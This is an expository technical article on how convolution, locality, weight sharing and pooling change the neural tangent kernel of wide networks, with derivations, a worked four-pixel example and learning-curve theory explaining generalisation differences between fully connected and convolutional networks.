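# How convolution changes the neural tangent kernel, and what follows for generalisation

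## Background: wide networks as kernel methods

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters called weights. Gradient descent tunes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of training examples. In a fully connected network (FCN), every unit takes input from the whole layer below. In a convolutional network (CNN), each unit takes input from a small patch of neighbouring inputs, and the same weights apply at every position. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that describes how such networks learn when their layers are extremely wide. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at one input also changes the output at the other. The NTK depends on the architecture, so it can be used to calculate how convolution affects generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set.

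An FCN can represent anything a CNN can, by setting the weights outside each patch to zero and copying the remaining ones across positions. Yet CNNs do much better on images when both are trained on the same number of them. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the gap can be very large. In their task, each input is d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the sum of squares of the first half exceeds that of the second half. An FCN that starts from Gaussian weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of d² examples, while a small CNN needs a number that doesn't depend on d. Since the FCN can represent the solution, the difference must come from which of the many functions that fit the data is found by training.

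There is a general theory of that choice for infinitely wide networks, but not for networks of ordinary size. At infinite width, training reduces to kernel regression, an older method with a closed formula for its predictions.

### Kernel regression

A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric function that scores the similarity of two inputs, with the condition that no matrix of its values has a negative eigenvalue. The dot product x·x′ is a kernel. So is the Gaussian function of the distance between x and x′. Given n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The weights minimise the squared training error plus a penalty, δ times the squared norm of the function, where the norm is large for functions that the kernel makes expensive. The solution is

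f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs (the Gram matrix), k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, y is the list of labels, and δ is the ridge. With δ = 0 the regression is ridgeless, and it returns the function with the smallest norm among those that fit every label exactly. The problem is convex, so it has a single solution that does not depend on a random start. Kernel methods differ only in the choice of kernel.

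### From gradient descent to a fixed kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that corresponds to a wide network. The derivation takes a few lines. Let f(x) be the network's output, θ the list of all its weights and ∇f(x) the gradient of the output with respect to θ. Take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors over the training set, and let gradient descent take infinitely small steps (gradient flow). The weights then move according to

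dθ/dt = − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule the output at any input x, in the training set or not, changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting gives

df(x)/dt = − Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Θₜ is the neural tangent kernel at time t. An error at xᵢ changes the output at x in proportion to the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to its weights at x and xᵢ, so outputs change together at inputs where they depend on the weights in the same way. If u is the vector of outputs on the training set and H(t) is the matrix of kernel values there, the equation becomes du/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

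The equation is exact for a differentiable network of any size, but it is of little use because H(t) depends on weights that change during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers of an FCN grow without bound, the kernel at random initialisation converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel also stays constant during training.

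The reason for the freezing is easiest to see in an example from Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. Take one hidden layer of N units and a single input number x,

f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼx),

with a smooth nonlinearity σ, fixed signs vⱼ = ±1 and trainable weights wⱼ. Each component of the gradient has size of order 1/√N, and there are N of them, so the gradient as a whole has length of order one. The second derivatives form a diagonal matrix, because no two weights interact, and its largest entry is again of order 1/√N. Only the largest entry matters for curvature, so the curvature vanishes as N grows while the gradient does not. During training each weight moves by about 1/√N, and the weights together travel a distance of order one. That is far enough to change the output by an amount of order one. It changes the gradient, and with it the kernel,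 by only about 1/√N.

Liu and colleagues argue that the kernel freezes because the network's curvature vanishes as width grows, and not, as many accounts have it, because the weights hardly move. Each weight changes little, they note, but the change in the weight vector as a whole is not small. If they are right, the kernel should fail to freeze in wide networks whose curvature stays large. They showed that this happens when the output layer is nonlinear or when there is a narrow layer between the wide ones.

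With H constant, the training equation has the solution u(t) − y = e^(−Ht)(u(0) − y). If the network's output starts at zero, then at the end of training its prediction is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ y,

with k(x) now the list of NTK values between x and the training inputs. This is exactly the ridgeless regression formula above, with the NTK as the kernel.

Real networks have finite width, so it matters how far they deviate from the infinite-width limit. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) bounds this deviation for FCNs with the ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, z). At initialisation, if a network has L hidden layers with widths of order L⁶/ε⁴ (times a logarithm), its kernel value for any given pair of inputs of length at most one is within (L + 1)ε of the limit, with high probability. The paper also shows that the fully trained network's prediction at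 a test point lies within ε of the NTK regression prediction, provided that a small constant multiplies the output, so that it starts near zero, and that the width exceeds a certain polynomial in n, the depth and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of H. This second result allows layers of equal width and training to the end, whereas Jacot and colleagues sent the widths to infinity one layer after another and covered only a finite training time.

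These bounds are weak as practical guarantees. For three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, they require about seven million units per layer, ignoring constants. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replaced a network by its first-order expansion in the weights around their starting values. They proved that, for a small enough learning rate, the outputs of the real and linearised networks stay within order 1/√N of each other. When they trained three-hidden-layer ReLU networks on 128 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset for 2¹⁷ steps, the change in the kernel shrank nearly as fast as 1/N, which is faster than the bound guarantees.

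### Two kernels from one network

A wide network also has a second kernel, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. At random initialisation, the outputs of an infinitely wide network at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and the NNGP kernel is their covariance, the average of f(x)f(x′) over random weights. Training only the last layer by gradient descent, with the other layers fixed at their random values, gives regression with the NNGP kernel, while training all layers gives regression with the NTK.

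The recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived for FCNs displays the relation. Write Σ⁽ˡ⁾ for the Gaussian process kernel of a network with l layers, and Σ̇⁽ˡ⁾ for the same average with the derivative of the nonlinearity in place of the nonlinearity itself. Then

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′).

The term Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training all the layers beneath it. Lee and colleagues point out that for the NNGP, the trained outputs over many random starts follow the posterior distribution of a Bayesian model. For the NTK they are still Gaussian, but in general they do not follow the posterior of any model.

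The recursion starts from the dot product x·x′ (plus a constant for the bias weights), and every later step uses only that number and the lengths of x and x′. An FCN's kernel therefore does not change when both inputs are rotated in the same way. It also does not change when the pixels of all images are shuffled by the same permutation, so it does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

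How well a kernel K suits a task depends on its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. A function φ is an eigenfunction of K with eigenvalue λ if the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over random inputs x′ equals λφ(x). K(x, x′) is the sum of λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over all the kernel's eigenfunctions.

A small case shows what this means. Let an input be a pair of signs (x₁, x₂), so that there are four inputs, all equally likely, and take the kernel K(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′/2)². It equals 4 when the two inputs agree, 1 when they differ in one sign and 0 when they differ in both. Multiplying out the square gives

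K(x, x′) = 1.5 + x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + 0.5 (x₁x₂)(x₁′x₂′).

The eigenfunctions are the constant function, x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂, with eigenvalues 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The kernel therefore gives more weight to functions of one variable than to the product of the two.

Those weights set the speed of training. If all four inputs are in the training set, the eigenvalues of the matrix H are four times those weights, and the error along the constant function, the single variables and the product decays as e^(−6t), e^(−4t) and e^(−2t) respectively. Jacot and colleagues derived the general result that gradient descent on a wide network converges fastest along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

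The same weights govern generalisation. Suppose we train on three of the four inputs, leaving out (−1, −1), and apply the ridgeless formula. When the target is the constant 1, the prediction at the missing input is 3/7, an error of 0.57. When the target is x₁, the right answer is −1 and the prediction is −1/7, an error of 0.86. When the target is the product x₁x₂, the right answer is 1 and the prediction is −5/7, an error of 1.71, which is worse than guessing zero. The regression fits the three training labels exactly in every case, using functions with large eigenvalues as far as it can. It therefore predicts badly when the target consists mainly of functions with small eigenvalues. This preference for large eigenvalues is called spectral bias.

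### How error falls with the number of examples

To turn spectral bias into a count of examples, expand the target function in the kernel's eigenfunctions, with coefficients cᵢ. The square cᵢ² is the target's power in eigenfunction i. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula for the test error, averaged over random training sets. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, extended it to noisy labels. Without noise it reads

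error(n) ≈ A · Σᵢ cᵢ² / (1 + nλᵢ/κ)².

The prefactor A is at least one and, for the power-law spectra below, stays bounded as n grows. The number κ sets a threshold. An eigenfunction with nλᵢ much larger than κ contributes almost no error, and one with nλᵢ much smaller contributes its full power. The equation that fixes κ can be arranged as

n = nδ/κ + Σᵢ nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + κ).

Each term of the sum lies between zero and one: close to one for eigenfunctions above the threshold, close to zero for those below. The sum is a soft count of the eigenfunctions the regression has learnt. With no ridge, that count must equal n. So n examples pay for about n eigenfunctions, in order of eigenvalue, and what remains is the target's power in all the others:

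**error(n) ≈ Σ cᵢ² over all i > n.**

Most theory of convolutional kernels uses some form of this rule. Favero (2025) gives the conditions for it in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*. The eigenvalues must fall with rank as λᵢ ~ i^(−a), the target's power must fall as cᵢ² ~ i^(−b), and b − 1 must be less than 2a. The error then falls as n^(−β) with β = b − 1. If b − 1 exceeds 2a, the small errors remaining in the learnt eigenfunctions dominate, and β stays at 2a.

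Halving the error takes four times as many examples when the exponent β is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many when β is 0.1. For a target in d variables with no structure beyond mild smoothness, β is at most about 1/d, so halving the error takes at least about 2ᵈ times as many examples. A kernel avoids this curse of dimensionality on a given task only if its leading eigenfunctions already hold most of the target's power.

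Canatar and colleagues isolated the effect of the target by comparing two pairs of MNIST digits. The eigenvalues of a two-layer NTK were nearly the same for images of 0 and 1 as for images of 8 and 9. The target for telling 0 from 1 had more of its power in the top eigenfunctions, and the error on that task fell faster, as the formula predicted.

The formula has not been proved in general. Bordelon and colleagues derived it both by treating n as a continuous variable and by the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics, and got the same result. It has rigorous support in special cases. Favero cites a proof of the rule for isotropic kernels when the data lie on a regular lattice. When the target is a random function whose covariance is the kernel, the error is proven to be at least the target's power beyond the first n eigenfunctions. The numerical support is good. On 8,000 MNIST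 images, the predicted curve matched both NTK regression and a trained three-layer network.

Some circumstances break the rule:

- **Noisy labels.** Noise adds an error term of its own, which can make the total error rise with more data before it falls.
- **A fixed ridge.** A ridge that does not shrink uses up part of the budget of n. The regression then learns only about the first n^(1/a) eigenfunctions, and Bordelon and colleagues find that β is smaller by the factor a.
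- **Small samples.** The exponent describes the far tail of the spectrum. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* gives examples in which the top few eigenvalues settle the error at small n, and the rate of decay is a poor guide.

Spectra with large groups of equal eigenvalues need separate treatment, and the main example is the FCN. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions of an FCN's kernel are the spherical harmonics, polynomials grouped by degree. About dᵏ/k! of them have degree k, and they all share one eigenvalue. The error therefore falls in steps as n grows. The regression learns the linear part of the target when n is of order d, and the quadratic part when n is of order d². In simulations by Bordelon and colleagues, a four-layer network with 500 units per layer began to learn a degree-two target only beyond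 200 examples, and it learnt nothing of a degree-four target in the range they tried.

This is one way to see the opening puzzle in kernel terms. The label that Li and colleagues chose compares sums of squares, so its lowest-degree part is quadratic. To learn that one quadratic pattern, the kernel of an FCN needs enough training examples to learn all of them. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and so about 4.7 million quadratic patterns. Real images are far from evenly spread over a sphere, so the count is only an illustration, but it suggests why a kernel that leaves out most of those patterns could need far fewer examples.

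### Filters, patches and the three architectures

Convolution changes the kernel through several separate design choices, and comparing networks that differ in one choice at a time shows what each contributes. The simplest versions have one hidden layer. An FCN with N hidden units computes

f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σₕ aₕ σ(wₕ·x + bₕ),

where each weight vector wₕ has d entries, one per input variable.

A locally connected network (LCN) first cuts the input into m patches x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ of q neighbouring variables each. For a greyscale image and a 3 × 3 window, q is 9. Each unit reads one patch:

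f(x) = (Nm)^(−1/2) Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ σ(wₕᵢ·x⁽ⁱ⁾ + bₕᵢ).

The restriction to patches is called locality. The weights wₕᵢ depend on the position i, so what the network learns about the top left corner of an image does not carry over to the bottom right.

A CNN drops that index and applies the same vector wₕ of q weights, called a filter, to every patch. This is called weight sharing. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a channel, and the width of a CNN is its number of channels. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image with a 9-pixel patch centred on every pixel, an FCN has 1,024 input weights per unit, an LCN has 9,216 per channel, and a CNN has 9 per channel.

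What happens after the filters is a further choice. A flattened readout gives every position in every channel its own output weight. Global average pooling (GAP) first averages each channel over all positions and then applies one output weight per channel:

f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σₕ aₕ (1/m) Σᵢ σ(wₕ·x⁽ⁱ⁾ + bₕ).

If there is a patch at every position and patches wrap around the edges (circular padding), shifting the input only reorders the terms of the inner sum, so the output does not change. A flattened readout lacks this invariance because a shift pairs each filter response with a different output weight. Deep versions stack several convolutional layers before the readout, so units in each higher layer depend on a larger region of the image.

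The derivation of the NTK makes no assumptions about how a network's units are connected, so it applies unchanged to LCNs and CNNs. However, the proofs that the kernel freezes depend on the architecture. Those described above are for FCNs, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points to similar results for other architectures.

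## Exact calculation: the kernels of the three architectures

The NTK is an inner product of gradients. With one hidden layer, these gradients are short enough to write out in full, and doing so for the FCN, the LCN and the CNN shows where locality and weight sharing enter the kernel.

### One hidden layer

Take the FCN with N hidden units and leave out the bias weights for now, so that f(x) = N^(−1/2) Σₕ aₕ σ(wₕ·x). The derivative of the output with respect to aₕ is N^(−1/2) σ(wₕ·x). With respect to the vector wₕ it is N^(−1/2) aₕ σ′(wₕ·x) x. Multiplying each derivative at x by the same derivative at x′, and adding up over all the weights, gives

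∇f(x)·∇f(x′) = (1/N) Σₕ [ σ(wₕ·x) σ(wₕ·x′) + aₕ² σ′(wₕ·x) σ′(wₕ·x′) x·x′ ].

The initial weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the right-hand side is an average of N independent draws. As N grows it converges to its expected value,

Θ(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)] + x·x′ E[σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)].

As in the general recursion for FCNs, the first term is the NNGP kernel and the second comes from training the hidden weights.

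For the ReLU nonlinearity both expectations have closed forms, which Arora and colleagues use throughout their algorithm. They depend on the cosine of the angle between the inputs, u = x·x′/(|x||x′|). Doubled, so that both equal 1 at u = 1, they are

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π and κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

The function κ₀ has a simple meaning. A ReLU unit is active at an input when its weighted sum is positive, and κ₀(u) is the fraction of the units active at x that are also active at x′. The kernel of the two-layer ReLU network is then

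Θ(x, x′) = |x||x′| κ(u), with **κ(u) = u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)**.

The example below needs only three values: κ(1) = 2, κ(1/2) ≈ 0.942 and κ(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. The kernel is positive even for inputs at right angles because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their product has a positive average. Favero writes the same function at half this scale, but the factor cancels in ridgeless regression.

In an LCN each weight belongs to one position. The derivative with respect to wₕᵢ involves only patch i of the input, and the gradient inner product multiplies it by the derivative at x′ with respect to the same weight, which involves only patch i of x′. Patches at different positions therefore never meet. Summing over the channels gives an FCN kernel for each position, and the factor 1/m in the square of the output's scale turns the sum over positions into an average:

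**Θ_LCN(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵢ Θ(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x′⁽ⁱ⁾).**

In a CNN with global average pooling, each derivative is itself an average over positions. The derivative with respect to aₕ, for instance, is N^(−1/2) (1/m) Σᵢ σ(wₕ·x⁽ⁱ⁾). The product of an average over the patches of x and an average over the patches of x′ contains every pair of patches:

**Θ_CNN(x, x′) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Θ(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x′⁽ʲ⁾).**

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021) prove both formulas in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*. The Θ on the right-hand side is the kernel of an FCN with q inputs instead of d, so the image size affects the kernels only through the number of patches. For a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels with a patch centred on every pixel, the LCN kernel averages 1,024 patch similarities and the pooled CNN kernel averages about a million.

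Pooling over smaller windows gives a kernel between these two. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* studies a network that sums the responses in each window of ω neighbouring positions and has a separate output weight for each window and channel. By the same argument as before, two patches contribute to the kernel only if some window contains both their positions. If a window starts at every position and windows cover at most half the image, the kernel includes a pair of patches r positions apart ω − |r| times, so the pair's weight falls linearly to zero as the distance grows. A window of one position leaves only pairs at the same position, and a window the size of the image gives all pairs the same weight.

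### A four-pixel example

The input x = (1,0|0,1) has four pixels in two non-overlapping patches. We compare it with the swapped input (0,1|1,0), which has the same patches in the other order, and the changed input (1,0|1,0), which differs from x only in its second patch. Every patch has norm one, and any two patches are either identical or orthogonal, so the patch kernel is always either κ(1) = 2 or κ(0) ≈ 0.318.

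| Kernel value | FCN | LCN | CNN with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x with itself | 4 | 2 | 1.16 |
| x with the swapped input | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| x with the changed input | 1.88 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Swapped, relative to x's own value | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Changed, relative to x's own value | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1 |

If x is the only training example and its label is 1, the ridgeless formula reduces to K(x′, x)/K(x, x). The relative similarity in each of the last two rows therefore equals the prediction at x′.

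For the swapped input, the FCN and the LCN both predict 0.16. The FCN kernel depends on the dot product of the whole inputs, which is zero. The LCN kernel depends on the dot products of patches at the same position, which are also zero. The pooled CNN predicts 1 because its kernel does not depend on the order of the patches, and the swapped input has the same patches as the original.

For the changed input, the FCN and LCN kernels differ, although both start from the same two patch cosines, 1 and 0. The FCN kernel averages the cosines and then applies κ, which gives κ(1/2) ≈ 0.94. The LCN kernel applies κ to each cosine and then averages, which gives (2 + 0.318)/2 ≈ 1.16. The LCN value is larger because κ is convex between 0 and 1, so one matching patch counts for more in the LCN kernel, whatever the other patch contains.

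The 1 in the bottom right corner of the table means that the pooled CNN's prediction at the changed input equals its prediction at x when x is the only training example. Regression can still fit different labels to these two inputs, because the changed input's kernel value with itself is 2, against 1.16 for x. The swapped input's kernel values are all the same as those of x, so regression with this kernel always gives x and the swapped input the same prediction.

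This invariance applies to reordering whole patches, but not yet to shifts. Shifting x one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around to the front, gives (1,1|0,0), which contains neither of the original patches and has a relative similarity to x of 0.78. With a patch at every pixel, four in all, the shift only reorders the patches and the similarity is 1 again.

Bias weights change the numbers but not the pattern. The *Supplementary material for ‘Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality’* (2021), by Favero and colleagues, includes them in the calculation. This is equivalent to adding an extra pixel with the value 1 to every patch, or to the whole input for an FCN. The relative similarity of x and the swapped input then rises to 0.35 for the FCN and 0.47 for the LCN, while the pooled CNN's stays at 1.

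### Several layers

Kernel regression predictions are weighted sums of kernel values, so the one-layer formulas limit what these networks can learn at infinite width. With the LCN kernel, every prediction is a sum of functions of single patches, g₁(x⁽¹⁾) + … + gₘ(x⁽ᵐ⁾). With the pooled CNN kernel, these functions are also all the same. Favero and colleagues' experiments use targets of exactly these two forms. Neither kernel can produce a term that depends jointly on two patches, unless one patch is large enough to include both.

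Further convolutional layers remove this limit, since a filter in the second layer combines the first layer's outputs at several neighbouring positions. The kernel of such a network therefore depends on how its outputs at different positions vary together. At infinite width the channels are independent, but the positions within a channel are not, because the same random filters act at all of them. So for each pair of inputs x and x′, the recursion for a CNN needs a table with an entry for every position i in x and every position j in x′, whereas the recursion for an FCN tracks a single number.

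Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, derived this recursion for the NNGP kernel and proved that the outputs become Gaussian as the numbers of channels in all layers grow together. Arora and colleagues derived it for the NTK and named the result the convolutional NTK (CNTK). In the version below, the image has d positions, each with its own patch, and positions wrap around at the edges. C is the covariance of the filter outputs before the nonlinearity, and Θ is their tangent kernel.

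| Step | FCN | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C = Θ = x·x′ | C(i, j) = Θ(i, j) = x⁽ⁱ⁾·x′⁽ʲ⁾/q |
| ReLU | K = √(vv′) κ₁(u) and K̇ = κ₀(u) | the same, for every pair (i, j) |
| Next layer's covariance | C = K | C(i, j) = average over r of K(i+r, j+r) |
| Next layer's tangent kernel | Θ = K̇Θ + K | Θ(i, j) = average over r of (K̇Θ + K)(i+r, j+r) |
| After the last ReLU | K̇Θ + K | T(i, j) = (K̇Θ + K)(i, j) |

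In the ReLU step, v is the covariance of x with itself at position i, v′ is the covariance of x′ with itself at position j, and u = C/√(vv′). Dividing C by √(vv′) turns it into a cosine, so the closed forms apply, and multiplying by √(vv′) afterwards restores the scale.

The only new operation is the average over the filter window. A filter output at position i is the sum, over places r in the window, of the weight for r times the activation at position i + r. Weights for different places are independent, so the covariance between the output at i for one image and the output at j for the other contains only products of activations that have the same weight. These activations are at positions i + r and j + r, for each of the q places r in the window.

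The tangent kernel follows the same pattern as in an FCN, and the window average applies to both of its terms.

To see what a second layer adds in the four-pixel example, we add a filter that takes in both patches on top of the first layer. We omit the constant 1/q throughout because it cancels in the ratios. For x with itself, the covariance after the window average is 1 and the tangent kernel is 2, so the final value is 1 × 2 + 1 = 3. For x and the swapped input, both patch cosines are zero, so the covariance after the window average and the tangent kernel are both κ₁(0) ≈ 0.318. The final value is κ₀(0.318) × 0.318 + κ₁(0.318) ≈ 0.60 × 0.318 + 0.49 ≈ 0.69, which is 0.23 of the value for x with itself. For x and the changed input, the covariance is 0.66, the tangent kernel is 1.16 and the final value is 1.57, a ratio of 0.52.

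These ratios show whether a kernel allows the two patches to interact. If every prediction is a sum of one-patch functions, changing both patches must lower the similarity by exactly twice as much as changing one. This holds for the one-layer LCN, whose similarity falls by 0.84 when both patches change and by 0.42 when one does. The corresponding falls are 0.84 and 0.53 for the FCN, and 0.77 and 0.48 for the two-layer convolutional network. In these two networks, changing the second patch lowers the similarity by less than changing the first, so the kernel includes functions of the two patches together.

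### How the readout ends the recursion

The recursion produces a table T with d × d entries for each pair of images, and the last layer of the network determines how to turn it into one number. Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*, set the two endings side by side:

- **Flattened readout:** the kernel is (1/d) Σᵢ T(i, i), the average of the diagonal.
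- **Global average pooling:** the kernel is (1/d²) Σᵢ Σⱼ T(i, j), the average of the whole table.

The reason is the same as with one hidden layer. With a flattened readout, the products of output weights from different positions average to zero, whereas with pooling every pair of positions contributes. Arora and colleagues obtain the same result by working backwards from the output. In their calculation, the readout is a table that multiplies the covariances. For flattening, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and for pooling every entry is 1/d².

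Geifman and colleagues point out that, with wrap-around edges, the entry for positions i and j equals the entry for the first position in both images after shifting x by i − 1 places and x′ by j − 1 places. The flattened kernel therefore averages a single-position kernel over shifts that move both images together, while the pooled kernel averages the same kernel over shifts that move each image independently. So shifting just one image leaves the pooled kernel unchanged but generally changes the flattened one.

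The invariance is only approximate with zero padding, which treats everything beyond the edge of the image as zeros. Arora and colleagues use zero padding, and their pooled kernel also differs from the one in the table above because they keep the network's first and last layers at their random initial values. This sets Θ to zero at the start and removes K from the final step. They fix these two layers because they have far fewer weights than the others, so training would change them proportionately more, which could change the kernel a great deal.

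### What the calculation costs

With pooling, the calculation needs every entry of the table. For n images of d pixels and L convolutional layers, it takes on the order of n²d²L operations. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images of 1,024 pixels each, which gives 1.25 billion pairs of images and about a million entries per pair. With 20 convolutional layers, the recursion has to update about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, each with several arithmetic operations.

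The flattened readout reduces computation by a factor of d. The window average computes entry (i, j) from entries (i + r, j + r), which preserves the distance between the two positions. Entries with i = j therefore depend only on other such entries, all the way down to the input. The flattened kernel needs only these entries, so the recursion can skip the rest, and the computation falls to order n²dL. Because only same-position covariances enter this kernel, it coincides with the kernel of an LCN.

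Novak and colleagues considered the exact pooled kernel impractical to evaluate, so they estimated it by averaging products of activations over M random networks with N channels each. The variance of the estimate falls roughly as 1/(MN). Arora and colleagues then showed that the exact calculation was feasible. In closed form, the ReLU step acts on each entry separately, which graphics processors do quickly. The program also needs to store only one d × d table for a pair of images, together with the variances of each image. They computed the exact pooled kernel of a network with 20 convolutional layers on all of CIFAR-10.

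They also tested whether finite networks give good enough estimates of the kernel, on the task of telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They used the inner products of gradients from randomly initialised 128-channel CNNs as the kernel and compared it with the exact CNTK. For an 11-layer pooled network, the estimated kernel classified 57% of the test images correctly and the exact kernel 95%. For a flattened network of the same depth, the figures were 88% and 93%. The gap for the pooled network varied greatly with depth and was only five points at 21 layers. Experiments with estimated kernels may therefore well understate the accuracy of the infinite-width kernel, particularly with pooling.

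Exact calculation is still "extremely slow", according to *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022), because it scales quadratically with the number of pixels. The paper therefore develops an approximation to the pooled CNTK.

### Whether the limit exists

The recursion gives the right kernel only if the gradient inner product converges to it as the number of channels grows. This is harder to prove for a CNN because the layer-by-layer argument of Jacot and colleagues does not extend easily to networks with shared weights.

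A second difficulty arises even in an FCN. Computing a gradient passes a signal backwards through the same weight matrices that produced the output, but the derivation of the recursion treats the weights in the backward pass as an independent random copy. Arora and colleagues justified this step for FCNs with ReLU units, and for CNNs they relied on earlier work by Greg Yang.

*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives a simple condition under which the shortcut leads to the correct limit. The output layer's weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. A weight matrix can interact with its own copy in the backward pass only through the output layer, and under this condition those interactions average to zero. The flattened and pooled readouts both meet the condition. Yang also constructs a network that violates it, for which the shortcut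 gives the wrong kernel.

The resulting theorem covers any architecture built from matrix multiplications and nonlinearities, including convolution, pooling, recurrence, attention and batch normalisation. At random initialisation, the tangent kernel of such a network converges to a deterministic limit, and the proof gives a procedure for calculating it. Yang compared the calculated limits with the kernels of simulated networks of width 64 to 8,192 for a recurrent network, a transformer and an FCN with batch normalisation, and found that they agreed.

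The companion paper *Tensor Programs I* (2019) establishes the Gaussian process limit for the same broad class of networks, with a pooled CNN as one of its worked cases. A second companion, *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), extends the tangent kernel result from initialisation to training, showing that a wide network of any of these architectures follows kernel gradient descent with the limiting kernel. The limit is therefore as well established for the CNTK as for the fully connected NTK. However, the width bounds of Arora and colleagues do not give the number of channels a CNN needs to come within a given distance of its kernel.

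### The same kernels on different tasks

Knowing a kernel exactly does not show that it will generalise well, and the four-pixel inputs illustrate why. Let A be the patch (1,0) and B the patch (0,1), so the possible inputs are AA, AB, BA and BB.

Suppose first that the label is the number of A patches, so AA, AB, BA and BB have labels 2, 1, 1 and 0. The pooled one-layer CNN predicts g(first patch) + g(second patch), so it has only two values to learn, g(A) and g(B). Training on AA and AB determines both, and its predictions for BA and BB are then exact. An LCN trained on the same two examples predicts 1.20 for BA and 0.20 for BB, because what it learns about the second patch does not transfer to the first. Its prediction for BB becomes exact once BA is added to the training set. An FCN trained on those three examples still predicts 0.38 for BB instead of 0.

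Now let the label be 1 if the first patch is A and 0 otherwise. The LCN again learns this perfectly from three examples. The pooled CNN cannot learn it from any number of examples, because it always makes the same prediction for AB and BA, which have different labels.

Finally, let the label be 1 if the two patches match and −1 if they differ. Any sum of one-patch functions satisfies f(AA) + f(BB) = f(AB) + f(BA), but here the labels sum to 2 on the left and −2 on the right. So the one-layer LCN and the one-layer pooled CNN cannot fit these labels, even with all four inputs in the training set. The FCN and the two-layer convolutional network fit all four.

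Only the labels differ between the three tasks, and the kernel formulas don't contain the labels, so each architecture's kernel is the same in all three. The ranking of the architectures on real images therefore depends on which of these tasks image recognition most resembles, which can't be determined from the kernels alone.

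## Exact calculation: weight sharing needs pooling to change the kernel

With a flattened readout, a CNN has the same kernel as an LCN, so kernel regression gives the same predictions for both, even though weight sharing lets the CNN use at one position what it learns at another. Novak and colleagues proved that the NNGP kernels are equal, and a slightly longer argument shows the same for the NTK.

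### One hidden layer

A CNN with one hidden layer and a flattened readout computes

f(x) = (Nm)^(−1/2) Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ σ(wₕ·x⁽ⁱ⁾).

The CNN differs from the LCN only in using the same filter wₕ at every position i. To compute the NNGP kernel, we expand f(x)f(x′), which gives a term for every pair of positions i and j, each with a factor aₕᵢaₕⱼ. The output weights are independent and have mean zero, so this factor averages to zero unless i = j. Each remaining term involves only patch i of x, patch i of x′ and one random filter, so sharing filters across positions doesn't change the kernel.

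For the NTK we also need the derivative with respect to the shared filter, which collects a contribution from every position. Its inner product with the same derivative at x′ is

(1/Nm) Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ aₕᵢ aₕⱼ σ′(wₕ·x⁽ⁱ⁾) σ′(wₕ·x′⁽ʲ⁾) x⁽ⁱ⁾·x′⁽ʲ⁾.

The terms with i ≠ j come from weight sharing. A training step that adjusts filter h because of patch i also changes the filter's response to patch j. That change is multiplied by aₕⱼ before it reaches the output, and the sign of aₕⱼ is unrelated to the sign of aₕᵢ. The change therefore moves the output in the right direction in about half the channels and in the wrong direction in the rest, so the changes cancel over many channels.

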